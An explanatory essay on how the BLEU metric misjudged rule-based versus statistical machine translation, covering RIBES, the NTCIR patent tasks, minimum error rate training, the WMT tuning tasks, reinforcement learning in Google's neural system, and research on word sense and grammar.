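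The results on editorials show that much of Systran's deficit on speeches came from unfamiliar text. The best German–English system fell from 27.3 BLEU points on speeches to 18.9 on editorials, while Systran fell only from 15.9 to 15.6. On editorials translated out of English, Systran ranked at or near the top by both BLEU and human judgment. BLEU still ranked it too low for translation into English. Judges gave its German–English editorials the highest average adequacy, but BLEU ranked them eighth.

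Koehn and Monz suspected that jargon was part of the problem, since BLEU gives no credit for synonyms, but they added that it could not be the whole explanation because the problem persisted in the French–English editorials. Rule-based systems may also be at a disadvantage because people who write rules tend to choose wording general enough to fit many similar sentences, while a statistical system stores the particular phrase that translators used in each case. The general wording can read well and still fail to match the reference.

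Many of the systems were too close for the judges to separate, and Koehn and Monz declined to draw strong conclusions about how well BLEU agreed with human judgments overall. Their results do support the narrower finding that BLEU underrated Systran, although the bias was smaller and less consistent than the first experiment suggested.

### Why Japanese word order defeats BLEU

Statistical systems translating from Japanese made mistakes much like those in the hypothetical shuffling of the Orejuela sentence. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the clause and usually gives a reason before its result, so a translator into English has to move long stretches of text. To keep their search manageable, phrase-based systems usually limited how far a phrase could move, so they often left whole clauses in the wrong place.

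*Automatic Evaluation of Translation Quality for Distant Language Pairs* (Isozaki, Hirao and colleagues, 2010) gives a Japanese–English example whose reference translation is "he was interested in world history because he read the book". Statistical systems typically swapped cause and effect, producing "he read the book because he was interested in world history". Rule-based systems, which analyse the grammar of the sentence, got it right. A popular online statistical service also turned "Mary killed John" into "John killed Mary".

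The translation that swaps cause and effect still gets a BLEU score of 0.74, which would normally indicate an excellent translation. All 11 words match, as do 9 of 10 pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 4 of 8 sequences of four. The only n-grams that fail to match are those around "because", where the two clauses meet. Longer clauses would raise the score further, because they would add matching n-grams while the mismatches stayed confined to the words around "because".

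The researchers, who worked at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, designed a metric that compares the order of words across the whole sentence. It became known as RIBES. The program first finds each output word's position in the reference. Where a word occurs more than once, like "he" in the example, the program uses its neighbours to decide which occurrence is meant. The swapped sentence becomes this list of positions:

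8, 9, 10, 11, 7, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6

It then takes every possible pair of words and checks whether the two are in the same order as in the reference. Eleven words make 55 pairs. The four words of "he read the book" are in the right order among themselves, which gives 6 correct pairs, and the six words of "he was interested in world history" give another 15. All the other pairs are reversed. The share of correct pairs is 21/55, or 0.38, about half the BLEU score. In statistical terms this is a rescaled version of Kendall's τ, a standard measure of rank correlation:

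τ = 2 × (correct pairs / all pairs) − 1 = −0.24

score = (τ + 1) / 2 = 0.38

A bad translation that shares only two words with the reference could still score 1 if those words were in the right order. To prevent this, Isozaki and colleagues multiplied this score by the share of output words that have a match, raised to a small power such as 1/4 to keep the penalty mild. In the example, every word has a match, so the score stays at 0.38.

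Because RIBES scores word order, it can give a correct translation a low score. If the reference is "the boy read the book", the correct passive "the book was read by the boy" has only 2 of 10 word pairs in order and scores below 0.2. RIBES therefore doesn't measure meaning any more than BLEU does, but it penalises word-order mistakes that BLEU mostly ignores.

Isozaki and colleagues tested their metric on 15 Japanese–English systems from a 2008 patent translation task. BLEU's ranking had a correlation of 0.515 with the judges' adequacy ranking, while the best versions of the new metric reached about 0.94. That figure is probably too high, because they chose among many versions using the same data. But word error rate, an older metric from speech recognition that heavily penalizes differences in word order, also reached 0.894. The advantage over BLEU evidently came from measuring word order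 and didn't depend on the details of one formula.

### Patent translation, by BLEU and by human judgment

A larger comparison followed in 2011 at NTCIR-9, a Japanese evaluation workshop. *Overview of the Patent Machine Translation Task at the NTCIR-9 Workshop* (Goto, Lu and colleagues) reports that the organisers made human evaluation the primary measure because they considered automatic scores unreliable for systems of different design. They supplied about 3.2 million Japanese–English sentence pairs for training. They also obtained commercial rule-based products and ran these themselves, since the companies had not entered.

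Paid evaluators rated 300 sentences per system by comparing the output with the original, so an unusual choice of words in the reference could not affect them. For some systems they also recorded how often a reader could understand the meaning of the source sentence from the translation. Six of the 19 Japanese–English systems show the pattern:

| System | Method | BLEU | RIBES | Adequacy (1–5) | Meaning understood |
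|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAPIO | Rule-based | 0.204 | 0.715 | 3.67 | 63% |
| RBMT1 | Rule-based, commercial | 0.189 | 0.708 | 3.53 | 57% |
| EIWA | Rule-based, then statistical editing | 0.317 | 0.740 | 3.43 | 49% |
| NTT-UT | Statistical | 0.284 | 0.720 | 2.75 | 25% |
| RWTH | Statistical | 0.303 | 0.675 | 2.66 | 24% |
| Standard phrase-based system | Statistical | 0.286 | 0.676 | 2.43 | 17% |

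The system that judges rated highest came 14th by BLEU. Another commercial rule-based product came fifth by adequacy and last by BLEU. Across all 19 systems, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.042, so BLEU was useless for choosing among them. This is much stronger evidence than the Systran experiment because it covers several rule-based systems and the gap in quality is large. The best rule-based system made the meaning clear in 63 per cent of sentences, compared with 25 per cent for the best statistical system.

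RIBES had a higher correlation, 0.632, but this was well below the figures in the paper that introduced it. For English–Japanese, the correlations were −0.029 for BLEU and 0.716 for RIBES.

On Chinese–English patents, by contrast, BLEU gave both commercial rule-based systems very low scores, 0.108 and 0.128, and the judges agreed that they were poor. Their adequacy ratings were 2.28 and 2.66, against 4.03 for the best statistical system. Across all the Chinese–English systems, BLEU's correlation with adequacy was 0.931. Chinese, like English, puts the verb before the object, so long-distance reordering is less of a problem than it is with Japanese. BLEU's misranking of rule-based systems is severe where they handle something well that n-grams hardly measure, such as Japanese word order.

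BLEU's ranking of systems for Japanese was also right for some uses. *Exploiting Patent Information for the Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Fujii, Utiyama and colleagues, 2009) describes a second test in the 2008 patent task, in which a program used the translations to search for patents. The search ignored word order, and its results followed BLEU closely, with statistical systems ahead of rule-based ones. The statistical systems were better at choosing words but worse at arranging them, so the BLEU ranking suited people who only wanted to find a patent but not those who had to read it in translation.

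### The critics' defence of BLEU

Callison-Burch and colleagues wanted researchers to keep using BLEU, since human judging was too expensive to replace it. They recommended it for tracking broad changes to a single system and for comparing systems built on similar principles, such as two phrase-based ones. Until someone found a better metric, they also accepted its use for setting a system's internal weights. They advised against using it to compare radically different systems or to measure improvements that n-grams capture poorly or that affect only a few sentences in a test. They added that rival metrics might have the same faults to some degree.

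The patent results support this advice. When Goto and colleagues left out the rule-based systems, BLEU's correlation with adequacy rose from −0.042 to 0.618 for Japanese–English and from −0.029 to 0.511 for English–Japanese. Both correlations are still mediocre. Comparing systems of similar design makes BLEU safer to use, but it doesn't help much if the systems differ mainly in how well they order words.

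However, BLEU could detect a large improvement in word order within statistical translation. In the English–Japanese task, a team from NTT and the University of Tokyo rearranged each English sentence into Japanese order before translating it. Its main system had the highest BLEU score, 0.395 against 0.319 for the standard phrase-based system, and the highest adequacy rating. Goto and colleagues thought this was the first time a statistical system had matched the best commercial rule-based ones on this task. Correcting the word order creates new matches with the reference as long as the words themselves are close to it.

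Even if everyone follows the critics' advice, unconventional systems cost more to evaluate. A research group with a new kind of system can't fairly compare it with existing ones by BLEU, so it must pay for human judgments, while a group that makes a small change to the standard system can use BLEU for free.

### Why rule-based research declined

BLEU could plausibly have helped end rule-based research, but other causes were clearly involved, and nobody seems to have documented a rule-based project that lost its funding, or a paper that was rejected, because of a low score. DARPA used a BLEU-like score as its primary measure from 2002, and a rule-based project in such a programme would have looked worse than it was. Reviewers who saw a low score might also have underrated the system.

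Statistical systems took less work to build for a new pair of languages than rule-based ones. Researchers could build them from parallel text and free software. The WMT organisers supplied both in 2006, and five of the 14 teams entered all six translation directions. A rule-based developer would have needed dictionaries and grammars for each language, and rules for converting one into the other.

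Rule-based systems had also become hard to improve. By 2007 the Japanese–English products could give human translators a rough draft to correct, but adding rules no longer reliably made them better. The systems had trouble choosing the right rule for the context from many candidates and producing natural prose. Meanwhile, the supply of parallel text and computing power was growing every year. A researcher could reasonably bet on statistical translation even while knowing that rule-based translation was ahead.

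In 2008, human judges of Japanese patent translation rated rule-based systems above statistical ones that had higher BLEU scores. The organisers published that result, kept human evaluation as the main measure in 2011, and found the same thing again for Japanese–English. Most teams still worked on statistical systems. Of the 12 that entered the Japanese–English task in 2011, only JAPIO submitted a purely rule-based system. This suggests that misleading scores were not the main reason for the decline of rule-based research, because otherwise it should have flourished in this community.

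Statistical systems passed the rule-based ones for English–Japanese patents in 2013. For Japanese–English, human judges did not rank statistical and neural systems above the rule-based ones until 2016. BLEU had already ranked statistical systems higher in 2008, about eight years before human judges did. Accurate human evaluation did not sustain rule-based research, though this is an imperfect test of BLEU's influence, because Japanese researchers used the same tools and published at the same conferences as everyone else, and BLEU may have influenced which methods they considered modern.

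The rules of the European competitions also put rule-based systems at a disadvantage unrelated to the choice of metric. Koehn (2008) reminded participants in WMT 2009 that the official measure was human ranking of sentences. He also wrote that rule-based systems, as well as Google's, had used additional resources and were included only for comparison. This made sense for a contest about who could learn most from the same data, but it meant that a dictionary developed over decades counted as an outside resource, even if the judges liked the translations it helped produce.

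Systran began adding statistical methods to its rules around 2004, before Callison-Burch and colleagues published their defence of its quality. Koehn's 2007 slides, *Evaluating Evaluation*, list Systran among the WMT participants both on its own and with statistical post-editing, in partnership with Canada's National Research Council and the University of Edinburgh. In this kind of post-editing, a statistical system learns from examples to rewrite the rule-based output so that it resembles human translation.

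Such a combination can correct faults, especially stilted wording and terms that are wrong for the subject. It also brings the output closer to the phrases in the references, so it can raise BLEU more than it raises quality. EIWA, which used this method for Japanese patents, had the highest BLEU score in its task, but judges preferred two purely rule-based systems. Systran would have chosen the same method whether it wanted better translations, better scores or both.

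## Systems trained to raise their BLEU score

Developers of statistical systems could get closer to the references more directly than Systran did with post-editing. A phrase-based system has a handful of adjustable weights, and *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) showed how a program could set them to the values that gave the highest BLEU score on a sample of text. This soon became standard practice, so researchers were using BLEU both to build their systems and to judge them.

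There is evidence that tuning a system's weights to raise its BLEU score improved its translations, as it should have if BLEU tracks quality closely. There is also evidence that tuning raised scores without improving translations in a way readers would notice, which would have put systems without such weights, including rule-based ones, at an unfair disadvantage on the test.

### How minimum error rate training works

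A phrase-based system rates every candidate translation on several features. Typical ones are how often the training text pairs these phrases, how natural the English is according to the language model, how far the phrases have moved from their original order, and how many words the output contains. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, used 16 features for Arabic and 14 for Chinese. The system multiplies each feature h by its weight λ, adds up the results and outputs the candidate with the highest total:

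total = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + … + λₘhₘ

Before 2003, researchers usually chose weights that made good translations as probable as possible under the model. That probability is only loosely related to the quality of the one translation the system outputs. Och's method, known as MERT, looks for the weights that produce the best-scoring output. It needs a tuning set of a few hundred or a few thousand sentences with reference translations, which researchers keep separate from the final test.

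1. The system translates the tuning set with some starting weights and saves a list of its best candidates for every sentence.
2. The program picks one weight and holds the others fixed. Each candidate's total is now a straight line: a constant from the other features, plus the chosen weight times the candidate's value on that feature.
3. For each sentence, the program works out which candidate's line is highest at each value of the weight. The winner can change only where two lines cross, so these are the only points it needs to calculate.
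4. It merges the points at which any sentence changes its winner. Between two neighbouring points the output for the whole tuning set stays the same, and so does its BLEU score. The program calculates one score per interval and moves the weight into the best interval.
5. It repeats this with the other weights until no change helps. Then the system translates the tuning set again with the new weights, adds any new candidates to the lists, and the search starts over. It ends when no new candidates appear.

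As a weight changes, BLEU stays flat and then suddenly jumps, so most training methods have no slope to follow towards better values. MERT instead calculates exactly where each jump occurs as one weight varies. It can still settle on a mediocre combination of weights, so researchers start it from many random points. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* later extended the method from lists of candidate translations to lattices, compact networks that hold far more candidates.

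Suppose a system has to translate "La pomme rouge est tombée de l'arbre", and the reference is "the red apple fell from the tree". It has only two features: a dictionary score, for how well the words match the French, and a fluency score. The dictionary weight stays at 1, and the program varies the fluency weight, λ. There are three candidates, with invented feature values:

| Candidate | Dictionary | Fluency | Total | BLEU |
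|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the apple red is fallen from the tree" | 5 | 1 | 5 + λ | 0 |
| "the red apple fell off the tree" | 4 | 2 | 4 + 2λ | 0.49 |
| "the red apple fell" | 0 | 4 | 4λ | 0.47 |

The first two lines cross where 5 + λ = 4 + 2λ, at λ = 1. The second and third cross where 4 + 2λ = 4λ, at λ = 2. The first and third also cross, at λ = 5/3, but the second candidate's total is higher there, so the winner doesn't change. The system outputs the word-for-word translation if λ is below 1, the good one if it is between 1 and 2, and the truncated one if it is above 2. The middle interval has the best BLEU score, so the program sets λ to, say, 1.5. If the tuning set had a second sentence whose winner changed at 1.4, the program would split the middle interval there and compare the BLEU score of both sentences together on each side.

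The truncated translation gets nearly the highest score. All its n-grams match, so only the brevity penalty lowers its score, to 0.47. Without the penalty it would score 1, and the program would choose a weight that made the system leave out the tree. Cer and colleagues thought that tuning to BLEU without the penalty would produce pathologically short translations. A flaw in a metric that may do little harm when researchers score a few finished systems matters much more when a program tries thousands of settings and keeps whichever scores best.

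### Och's comparison of tuning measures

Och tuned one Chinese–English system to several measures in turn and scored each version on all of them. Four of the versions had these results on the test set:

| Tuned to | BLEU | NIST score | Word error rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older probability criterion | 11.3 | 5.76 | 68.0 |
| Word error rate | 13.5 | 6.28 | 68.3 |
| NIST score | 16.4 | 6.80 | 73.3 |
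| BLEU | 17.2 | 6.66 | 76.1 |

Of the four versions, the one tuned to BLEU scored best on BLEU but worst on word error rate. The one tuned to the NIST score, Doddington's variant of BLEU, did best on the NIST score. The version tuned to word error rate did practically the same on that measure as the version trained by the older criterion. The ranking therefore depended heavily on the measure used.

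A gain from 11.3 to 17.2 is very large, but much of it came from longer output. The BLEU-tuned version produced about 28,000 words, and the one trained by the older criterion produced about 22,000. If the references were roughly as long as the BLEU-tuned output, the brevity penalty lowered the shorter version's score by about a quarter. Without the penalty, that version would have scored about 15, so better wording would account for a little over two points of the gain. The extra length probably did help readers, since a translation that is a fifth too short is likely to be missing content. But a developer could have corrected the length by adjusting one weight by hand. Och reported only automatic scores, so we can't tell from his experiment how much of the remaining gain a reader would have noticed.

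### Tuning to metrics that agreed better with judges

By 2010, several metrics agreed with human judges better than BLEU did, including METEOR and TERp, a refined version of the edit-counting metric TER. To test whether tuning systems to such metrics would improve their translations, Cer and colleagues tuned a Chinese–English and an Arabic–English system to each of more than a dozen metrics and combinations of metrics. They kept each system's phrase table and language model the same, so its versions differed only in their weights.

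They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare pairs of versions on 200 sentences. Three people judged each pair of translations. The workers saw a human reference and chose the translation that was easier to read and better conveyed its meaning. Six of the comparisons set the version tuned to standard BLEU against one tuned to TERp or to one of two standard settings of METEOR:

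| Language | Rival tuned to | Lead of the BLEU-tuned version, in BLEU points | Readers preferring the BLEU-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | TERp | 3.5 | 57.5% |
| Chinese | METEOR | 1.8 | 47.5% |
| Chinese | METEOR, ranking setting | 1.1 | 54.5% |
| Arabic | TERp | 0.7 | 49% |
| Arabic | METEOR | 4.9 | 54.5% |
| Arabic | METEOR, ranking setting | 3.2 | 62% |

Only the 57.5 and 62 per cent figures are statistically significant. Three of the 25 comparisons that Cer and colleagues listed were significant at the 5 per cent level, and about one would be expected by chance. But a test on 200 sentences could easily miss a real preference of 55 per cent. Cer and colleagues concluded that BLEU and the NIST score were still the best general choice for tuning.

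I would be hard to argue from these results that tuning to BLEU harmed translations.

These results show how large an advantage a system could get on the test by tuning to it. In Arabic, the BLEU-tuned version led the METEOR-tuned one by 4.9 points, but readers' preference for it was small enough to be due to chance. In Chinese, it led by 1.8 points, but slightly more readers preferred the METEOR-tuned version.

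Researchers had a good reason to tune to BLEU whatever they thought of it, because a group that preferred METEOR and tuned its system to it could lose several points on the measure that reviewers wanted to see. In 2011 researchers still tuned almost exclusively to BLEU. Rule-based systems had no comparable set of weights, so their developers couldn't tune them to BLEU in this way.

A metric's agreement with human judges turned out to be a poor guide to how well it works for tuning. Researchers validate a metric on the output of finished systems, most of which make ordinary mistakes. A tuning program also produces unusual output, and it keeps any that the metric overrates. METEOR's standard setting, for instance, gives much more weight to recall than to precision, so it favours long translations. Speed was another obstacle. For Chinese, tuning to BLEU took 24 hours, excluding translation time,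 and tuning to one version of TERp took 393 hours.

### The WMT tuning tasks

WMT's organisers set up a shared test of tuning metrics in 2011. They gave a few invited teams the same Urdu–English system, and each team used MERT and its own metric to set the system's weights. Human judges then compared the translations.

The BLEU-tuned version won or tied 79 per cent of its comparisons, compared with 76 per cent for the version tuned to METEOR and 68 per cent for the one tuned to TESLA, another new metric. Each of the three won 27 or 28 per cent outright. Judges called 47 per cent of the pairs a tie, excluding comparisons with the human reference. Yet in the same year's test of metrics on finished systems, nearly all the rival metrics matched human rankings of translations into English more closely than BLEU did.

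The only clear difference was that a version tuned to a metric called ROSE produced long, garbled translations and won or tied only 5 per cent of its comparisons. The organisers suspected a programming error. Whatever the cause, the other teams had the same translation rules and language model, so bad weights can evidently ruin a good system. This indirectly supports the view that tuning to BLEU brought real gains, because it reliably found weights that worked.

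The organisers warned that Urdu–English output was still poor, and that people may not be good at telling one bad translation from another. TESLA's designers repeated the test with three European language pairs and found that judges preferred the TESLA-tuned versions. The designers had a stake in the result, but it suggests that a better metric could help once the translations were good enough for people to see the difference.

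WMT's *Shared Task* (2015) followed the 2011 design. It used a hierarchical system, whose phrases can contain gaps, to translate between English and Czech. In the Czech–English results, judges could not reliably separate the five best tuned versions. Two of these were the organisers' own, tuned to BLEU by different search methods. The METEOR-tuned version ranked in the next group down.

The task ran again in 2016 with larger models. Jawaid, Kamran and colleagues (2016) suggested in *Results of the WMT16 Tuning Shared Task* that adjusting a few weights probably could not make such systems differ much. If so, the tuning tasks provide little evidence about how good BLEU is as a target. They mainly show that the weights have limited influence in a system with a large phrase table and language model, so tuning them to a flawed metric can do only limited damage.

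### Very high BLEU scores and bad translations

Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann removed that limit in *Climbing Mount BLEU* (2016). In an earlier account of the work, *BLEU Is Not the Colour* (2014), they explained that they wanted high-quality translations for tuning and expected to get them by pushing BLEU as high as a phrase-based system could go.

Researchers trained a German–English system on 1.5 million sentences from the European Parliament and used it to translate 52 news documents. A second program then made random changes to each translation, such as choosing a different phrase from the system's phrase table or swapping two phrases. It scored each result against the reference translation and kept a change only if the document's BLEU score rose. After about 33 million proposed changes, the average score had risen from 19.3 to 50.4.

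The three researchers compared the old and new versions of the first 100 sentences without being told which was which. They judged the new version worse in 59 cases, better in 23 and equal in 18. The declines were often large, while the improvements were mostly slight.

In one example, the reference was "in this sense , the measures will partially undermine the american democratic system". The ordinary system's translation was clumsy and made the measures the thing undermined, but a reader could guess the meaning. The high-scoring version was "the democratic system in this sense , the measures partially undermine the american", which is three pieces of the reference in the wrong order. Scored as single sentences, the clumsy translation gets about 0.21 and the scrambled one about 0.58. Callison-Burch and colleagues had described similar rearrangements as a theoretical possibility ten years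 earlier.

The program could not reproduce the references because the phrase table lacked many of the phrases it needed. Smith and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the real references with random translations built from the table, which raised the average score to 98.4. A system trained on news would have had more of the right phrases, and its highest-scoring translations would probably have been better.

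The program looked at the references for the text it was translating, which no real system does. Smith and colleagues didn't think the experiment refuted BLEU. They thought BLEU was often good at comparing translations that people had produced without trying to raise it, but that this didn't mean it would work well as the target of a search. They also found that as BLEU rose, the translations scored worse on the system's ordinary features. An ordinary tuned system chooses translations that do well on those features, so it is unlikely to produce this kind of nonsense.

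### Reinforcement learning in Google's neural system

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, so training it on a metric could in principle change its output far more than MERT could. Google tried this in 2016 with the system it was developing to replace its phrase-based translator. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu and colleagues (2016) first trained the network in the usual way, to give the reference translation as high a probability as possible. This training treats all other translations as wrong, even though some are much better than others.

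They then added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the network generates translations itself and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. BLEU works badly on single sentences, so they used a similar metric called GLEU. It counts the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with the reference, then divides that count by the total number of such sequences in the output and, separately, by the total number in the reference. The score is the lower of the two results. "The red apple fell" contains 10 such sequences, all of which match, but the full reference has 22, so its GLEU score is 10/22, or 0.45.

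For each sentence, the program estimated the network's average score from 15 sampled translations. Training then raised the probability of translations that scored above this average and lowered it for the others. The researchers also kept some weight on the original training objective to stabilise training, and stopped when BLEU no longer improved on a separate set of sentences.

For English–French, the extra stage raised the average BLEU score of a single network from 38.95 to 39.92. For English–German, the score rose by about 0.4 on the sentences used to decide when to stop training, but fell slightly on the test set, from 24.67 to 24.60.

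Google had also adjusted the search for the best translation so that it no longer favoured short output or skipped parts of the source. On the French development data, reinforcement learning added 1.7 BLEU points without these adjustments but only 0.8 with them. As in Och's experiment, some of the benefit of training on BLEU came from making translations more complete.

Google also had people who knew both languages rate 500 English–French translations from 0 to 6. The translations came from combinations of eight networks, whose BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16 after reinforcement learning, while their average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. The best phrase-based system had a BLEU score of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87, and the human references were rated 4.82.

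Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons why the ratings had not risen: 500 sentences might be too few, a gain of 0.81 points might be too small for people to notice, or BLEU might not match what people value. The first two are plausible. Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one raised the rating by about 0.18 for each BLEU point. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added about 0.14, which a test of this size could have missed. The ratings give no sign that readers benefited, but they don't rule it out.

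Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because it doubted that the higher BLEU score meant better translations. It could afford to check with human raters, whereas a research group that relied on BLEU alone would have seen only the improved score. Wu and colleagues still presented their BLEU score of 41.16 as a state-of-the-art result on the public test.

Later work found that reinforcement learning generally did little for translation. *A Study of RL for NMT* (2018), which Heidelberg University's *RL in NMT* summarises, reported only marginal improvements over well-tuned systems, and extra text in a single language helped more. Experiments described in Libovicky's *Machine Translation Weekly 25* (2020) suggest why. Reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of words that were already likely, and the experimenters never saw it promote a correct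 word that the network had rated very unlikely. Such a weak method could bring few real improvements, but it was also unlikely to make a network produce the scrambled sentences that Smith and colleagues found.

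## Research on word meaning, grammar and context that showed no BLEU gain

When developers tune a system to BLEU, a new component that improves something n-grams hardly measure gets little weight, and the final score shows no benefit. Callison-Burch and colleagues worried that researchers had dismissed good ideas for this reason. They named three papers on word meaning and grammar that reported no BLEU gain, and suggested that the work might "deserve a second look" with a more targeted human evaluation. Research on context across sentences later ran into the same problem.

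When a method showed no BLEU gain, BLEU may have failed to detect a real improvement, the method may not have worked yet, or poor tools and scarce data may have held back a good idea. Later results help to separate these explanations, because if BLEU could not detect better word choice or grammar, improved versions of the same methods should also have failed to raise it.

### Word meaning

The Chinese word "chongji" can mean a shock or an impact, and a translator has to tell which from the context. Word sense disambiguation is the task of doing this automatically. A program typically looks at the surrounding words and the grammar of the sentence, then picks one meaning from a fixed list. Statistical translation systems used much less context, so many researchers assumed that sense disambiguation would improve their translations. Carpuat and Wu (2005), in *Word Sense Disambiguation vs. Statistical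 Machine Translation*, tested that assumption and got a negative result.

They based their program on the clear winner of an international contest in Chinese sense disambiguation. The program covered 20 words, with about 37 labelled training examples for each. They matched every sense with possible English translations and tested the program on 175 news sentences containing the words. BLEU fell from 0.131 to 0.124 when the program restricted the choices of a word-based statistical system during translation, and to 0.125 when it replaced the system's chosen word afterwards.

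The sense program sometimes correctly chose "impact" where the translation system would have used "shock". But the system couldn't fit "impact" properly into a sentence, and produced phrases such as "against Japan for peace constitution impact". In another sentence, the system working alone wrote that a new president "will still face old problems". With the sense program restricting its choices, it wrote "will face problems still to be outdated", which deserved the lower BLEU score it received.

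Carpuat and Wu considered whether BLEU had missed an improvement, since it can penalise a correct word in a clumsy phrase. They rescored the output on single words only, and the results were much the same. For the sentences containing "chongji", BLEU rose from 0.140 to 0.149. They had no human ratings and only a small test set, so they could have missed a slight improvement in meaning, but nothing in their results suggests that BLEU missed a large one.

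Word choice in statistical translation still had much room for improvement. In separate work, Carpuat and Wu tested a statistical translation system on the contest's task of choosing word senses, and it did significantly worse than every dedicated program they compared it with. The steady rise in BLEU scores had given the impression that such systems already chose words well.

Two years later, Carpuat and Wu got a positive result by changing the task. In *Improving Statistical Machine Translation using Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007), they dropped the fixed list of senses and trained a program on the translation system's own parallel text to choose among the translations already in the phrase table. The program now supplied a probability for the system to weigh against its other features, rather than imposing its choice. On a NIST test of 1,788 news sentences, BLEU rose from 20.4 to 20.9,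 and seven other automatic scores also improved. In *How Phrase Sense Disambiguation outperforms Word Sense Disambiguation for Statistical Machine Translation*, also from 2007, they argued that disambiguating whole phrases, not just single words, was important.

In the same year, Chan, Ng and Chiang (2007), in *Word Sense Disambiguation Improves Statistical Machine Translation*, added a similar component to Hiero, a stronger translation system. BLEU rose from 29.73 to 30.30, a small but statistically significant gain. The precisions behind these scores are a little surprising:

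| Length | Without sense component | With sense component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.73% | 74.82% |
| 2 | 40.14% | 40.40% |
| 3 | 21.83% | 22.45% |
| 4 | 11.93% | 12.42% |

A component meant to choose the right words hardly changed how many single words matched the reference translations. About nine-tenths of the BLEU gain came from sequences of three and four words. The component may have helped mainly by choosing words that fitted together better. Both teams relied on automatic scores, so it isn't clear how often their systems corrected errors in meaning.

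The most likely explanation for the 2005 result on word meaning is that the method didn't work yet. The same researchers got a BLEU gain with the same languages once they had built the word-meaning component into the system properly.

### Grammar

Most statistical systems of the early 2000s scored their English output by how likely each word was given the two before it. A sentence can score well at every word and still lack a verb. In *Syntax-based Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, Charniak, Knight and Yamada (2003) replaced this score with one from a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, so that translations with a plausible English structure scored higher.

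They tested it on 347 short sentences of Chinese news and sorted the translations by whether the grammar and the meaning were right:

| System | Both right | Only grammar right | Only meaning right | Both wrong | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the parser | 45 | 67 | 70 | 164 | 0.072 |
| Same translation model, three-word check | 31 | 19 | 87 | 209 | 0.103 |
| Older word-based system | 26 | 11 | 87 | 223 | 0.072 |

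The parser increased the number of fully correct translations by 45 per cent, but BLEU fell by 30 per cent. Charniak and colleagues thought that BLEU rewarded local word choice more than the accuracy of the whole sentence. Their system also produced no output for 14 sentences, which would have lowered its score, but that is probably too few to explain most of the fall.

Whether the parser made the system better depends on how the translations are used. A company that pays people to correct machine translations would welcome the additional perfect translations. But with the parser, the system got the meaning right no more often (115 times, against 118 without it), and it produced many more grammatical sentences with the wrong meaning, which could mislead a reader more than obvious nonsense. Charniak and colleagues didn't report who sorted the translations, or whether the judges knew which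 system had produced them. Even so, this is good evidence that BLEU can miss a large improvement in grammar.

A much bigger attempt followed in the summer of 2003, at a workshop at Johns Hopkins University. In their final report, *Syntax for Statistical Machine Translation*, Och, Gildea and colleagues (2004) wrote that one of the best statistical systems of the time still made "obvious 'stupid' grammatical errors", such as "Indonesia that oppose the presence of foreign troops". The system listed 1,000 candidate translations for each sentence, and the team added features, many of them grammatical, to help it choose one.

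*A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*, by Och, Gildea and colleagues, reports the effect of adding individual features to a system with a BLEU score of 31.6. The best grammatical feature raised the score to 32.0, which was within the margin of error of about 0.8 points. Only one feature produced a significant gain by itself, raising the score to 32.5. It ignored grammar and word order, and seemed to stop the system from leaving out important words.

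The team suspected that BLEU might be part of the problem. If it was not sensitive enough to grammar, it could hide an improvement in the output. It could also lead the tuning program to give the grammatical features the wrong weights. But the experiment had other difficulties that would have remained with a perfect metric:

- The parser gave the machine's faulty sentences a higher probability than human translations, partly because the machine used more common words.
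- One grammatical model was so slow that ten processors working for about five days covered less than 30 per cent of the sentences.
- The candidate lists offered limited room for improvement. When the team picked the candidates closest to one human translation and scored them against three others, BLEU rose only from 28.3 to 31.7. A human translator scored 35.8.

Another kind of grammar soon raised BLEU by much more. Chiang (2005), in *A Hierarchical Phrase-Based Model for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced Hiero, whose phrases can contain gaps. One of his examples is a Chinese sentence meaning "Australia is one of the few countries that have diplomatic relations with North Korea". An ordinary phrase-based system translated the pieces correctly but put them in the wrong order, roughly as "Australia is diplomatic relations with North Korea is one of the few countries". Hiero could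 learn rules such as these from parallel text:

1. "yu X you Y" becomes "have Y with X". This gives "have diplomatic relations with North Korea".
2. "X de Y" becomes "the Y that X". This gives "the few countries that have diplomatic relations with North Korea".
3. "X zhiyi" becomes "one of X", which completes the phrase.

Hiero scored 0.288, compared with 0.268 for the phrase-based system. As in the English–Japanese patent task, BLEU could detect better word order.

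Hiero's rules, however, came from patterns in the parallel text and often didn't resemble a linguist's grammar. When Chiang added a feature that used a parser to favour real grammatical units, the BLEU score rose only from 0.2877 to 0.2881. This might suggest that BLEU rewarded statistical patterns but not linguistic knowledge.

Evidence against that came a year later from the translation company Language Weaver. Marcu, Wang and colleagues (2006), in *SPMT*, built systems whose rules did use English grammar. A rule could specify that a certain Chinese phrase becomes a noun phrase, or a verb phrase that is missing its object. A combination of these systems scored 34.1 BLEU on the test set, compared with 31.5 for a strong phrase-based system. Three English speakers then rated translations of 138 short sentences from 1 to 5. The phrase-based output averaged 3.10 and the grammar-based output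 3.38, and all three judges preferred the grammar-based output. Marcu and colleagues concluded that they could go on using BLEU to improve their systems.

BLEU may even have exaggerated the improvement. On short sentences from the development set, the combined system closed 44 per cent of the gap between the phrase-based system and a human translation when measured by BLEU, but only 18 per cent when measured by the judges' ratings. The developers had tuned the systems to BLEU on sentences from the same set, which probably inflated the BLEU figure.

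By 2008, a grammar-based system had the highest score of any single system in one track of NIST's Chinese–English evaluation. In 2009, its developers raised its BLEU score from 39.5 to 40.6 by adding more than 250 features, as Chiang, Knight and Wang reported in *11,001 New Features for Statistical Machine Translation*. Some of these features made the system more likely to insert words such as "is" and "are", which often have no equivalent in the Chinese. Together, the features also stopped it from moving "X said" from the beginning of a sentence to the middle or end.

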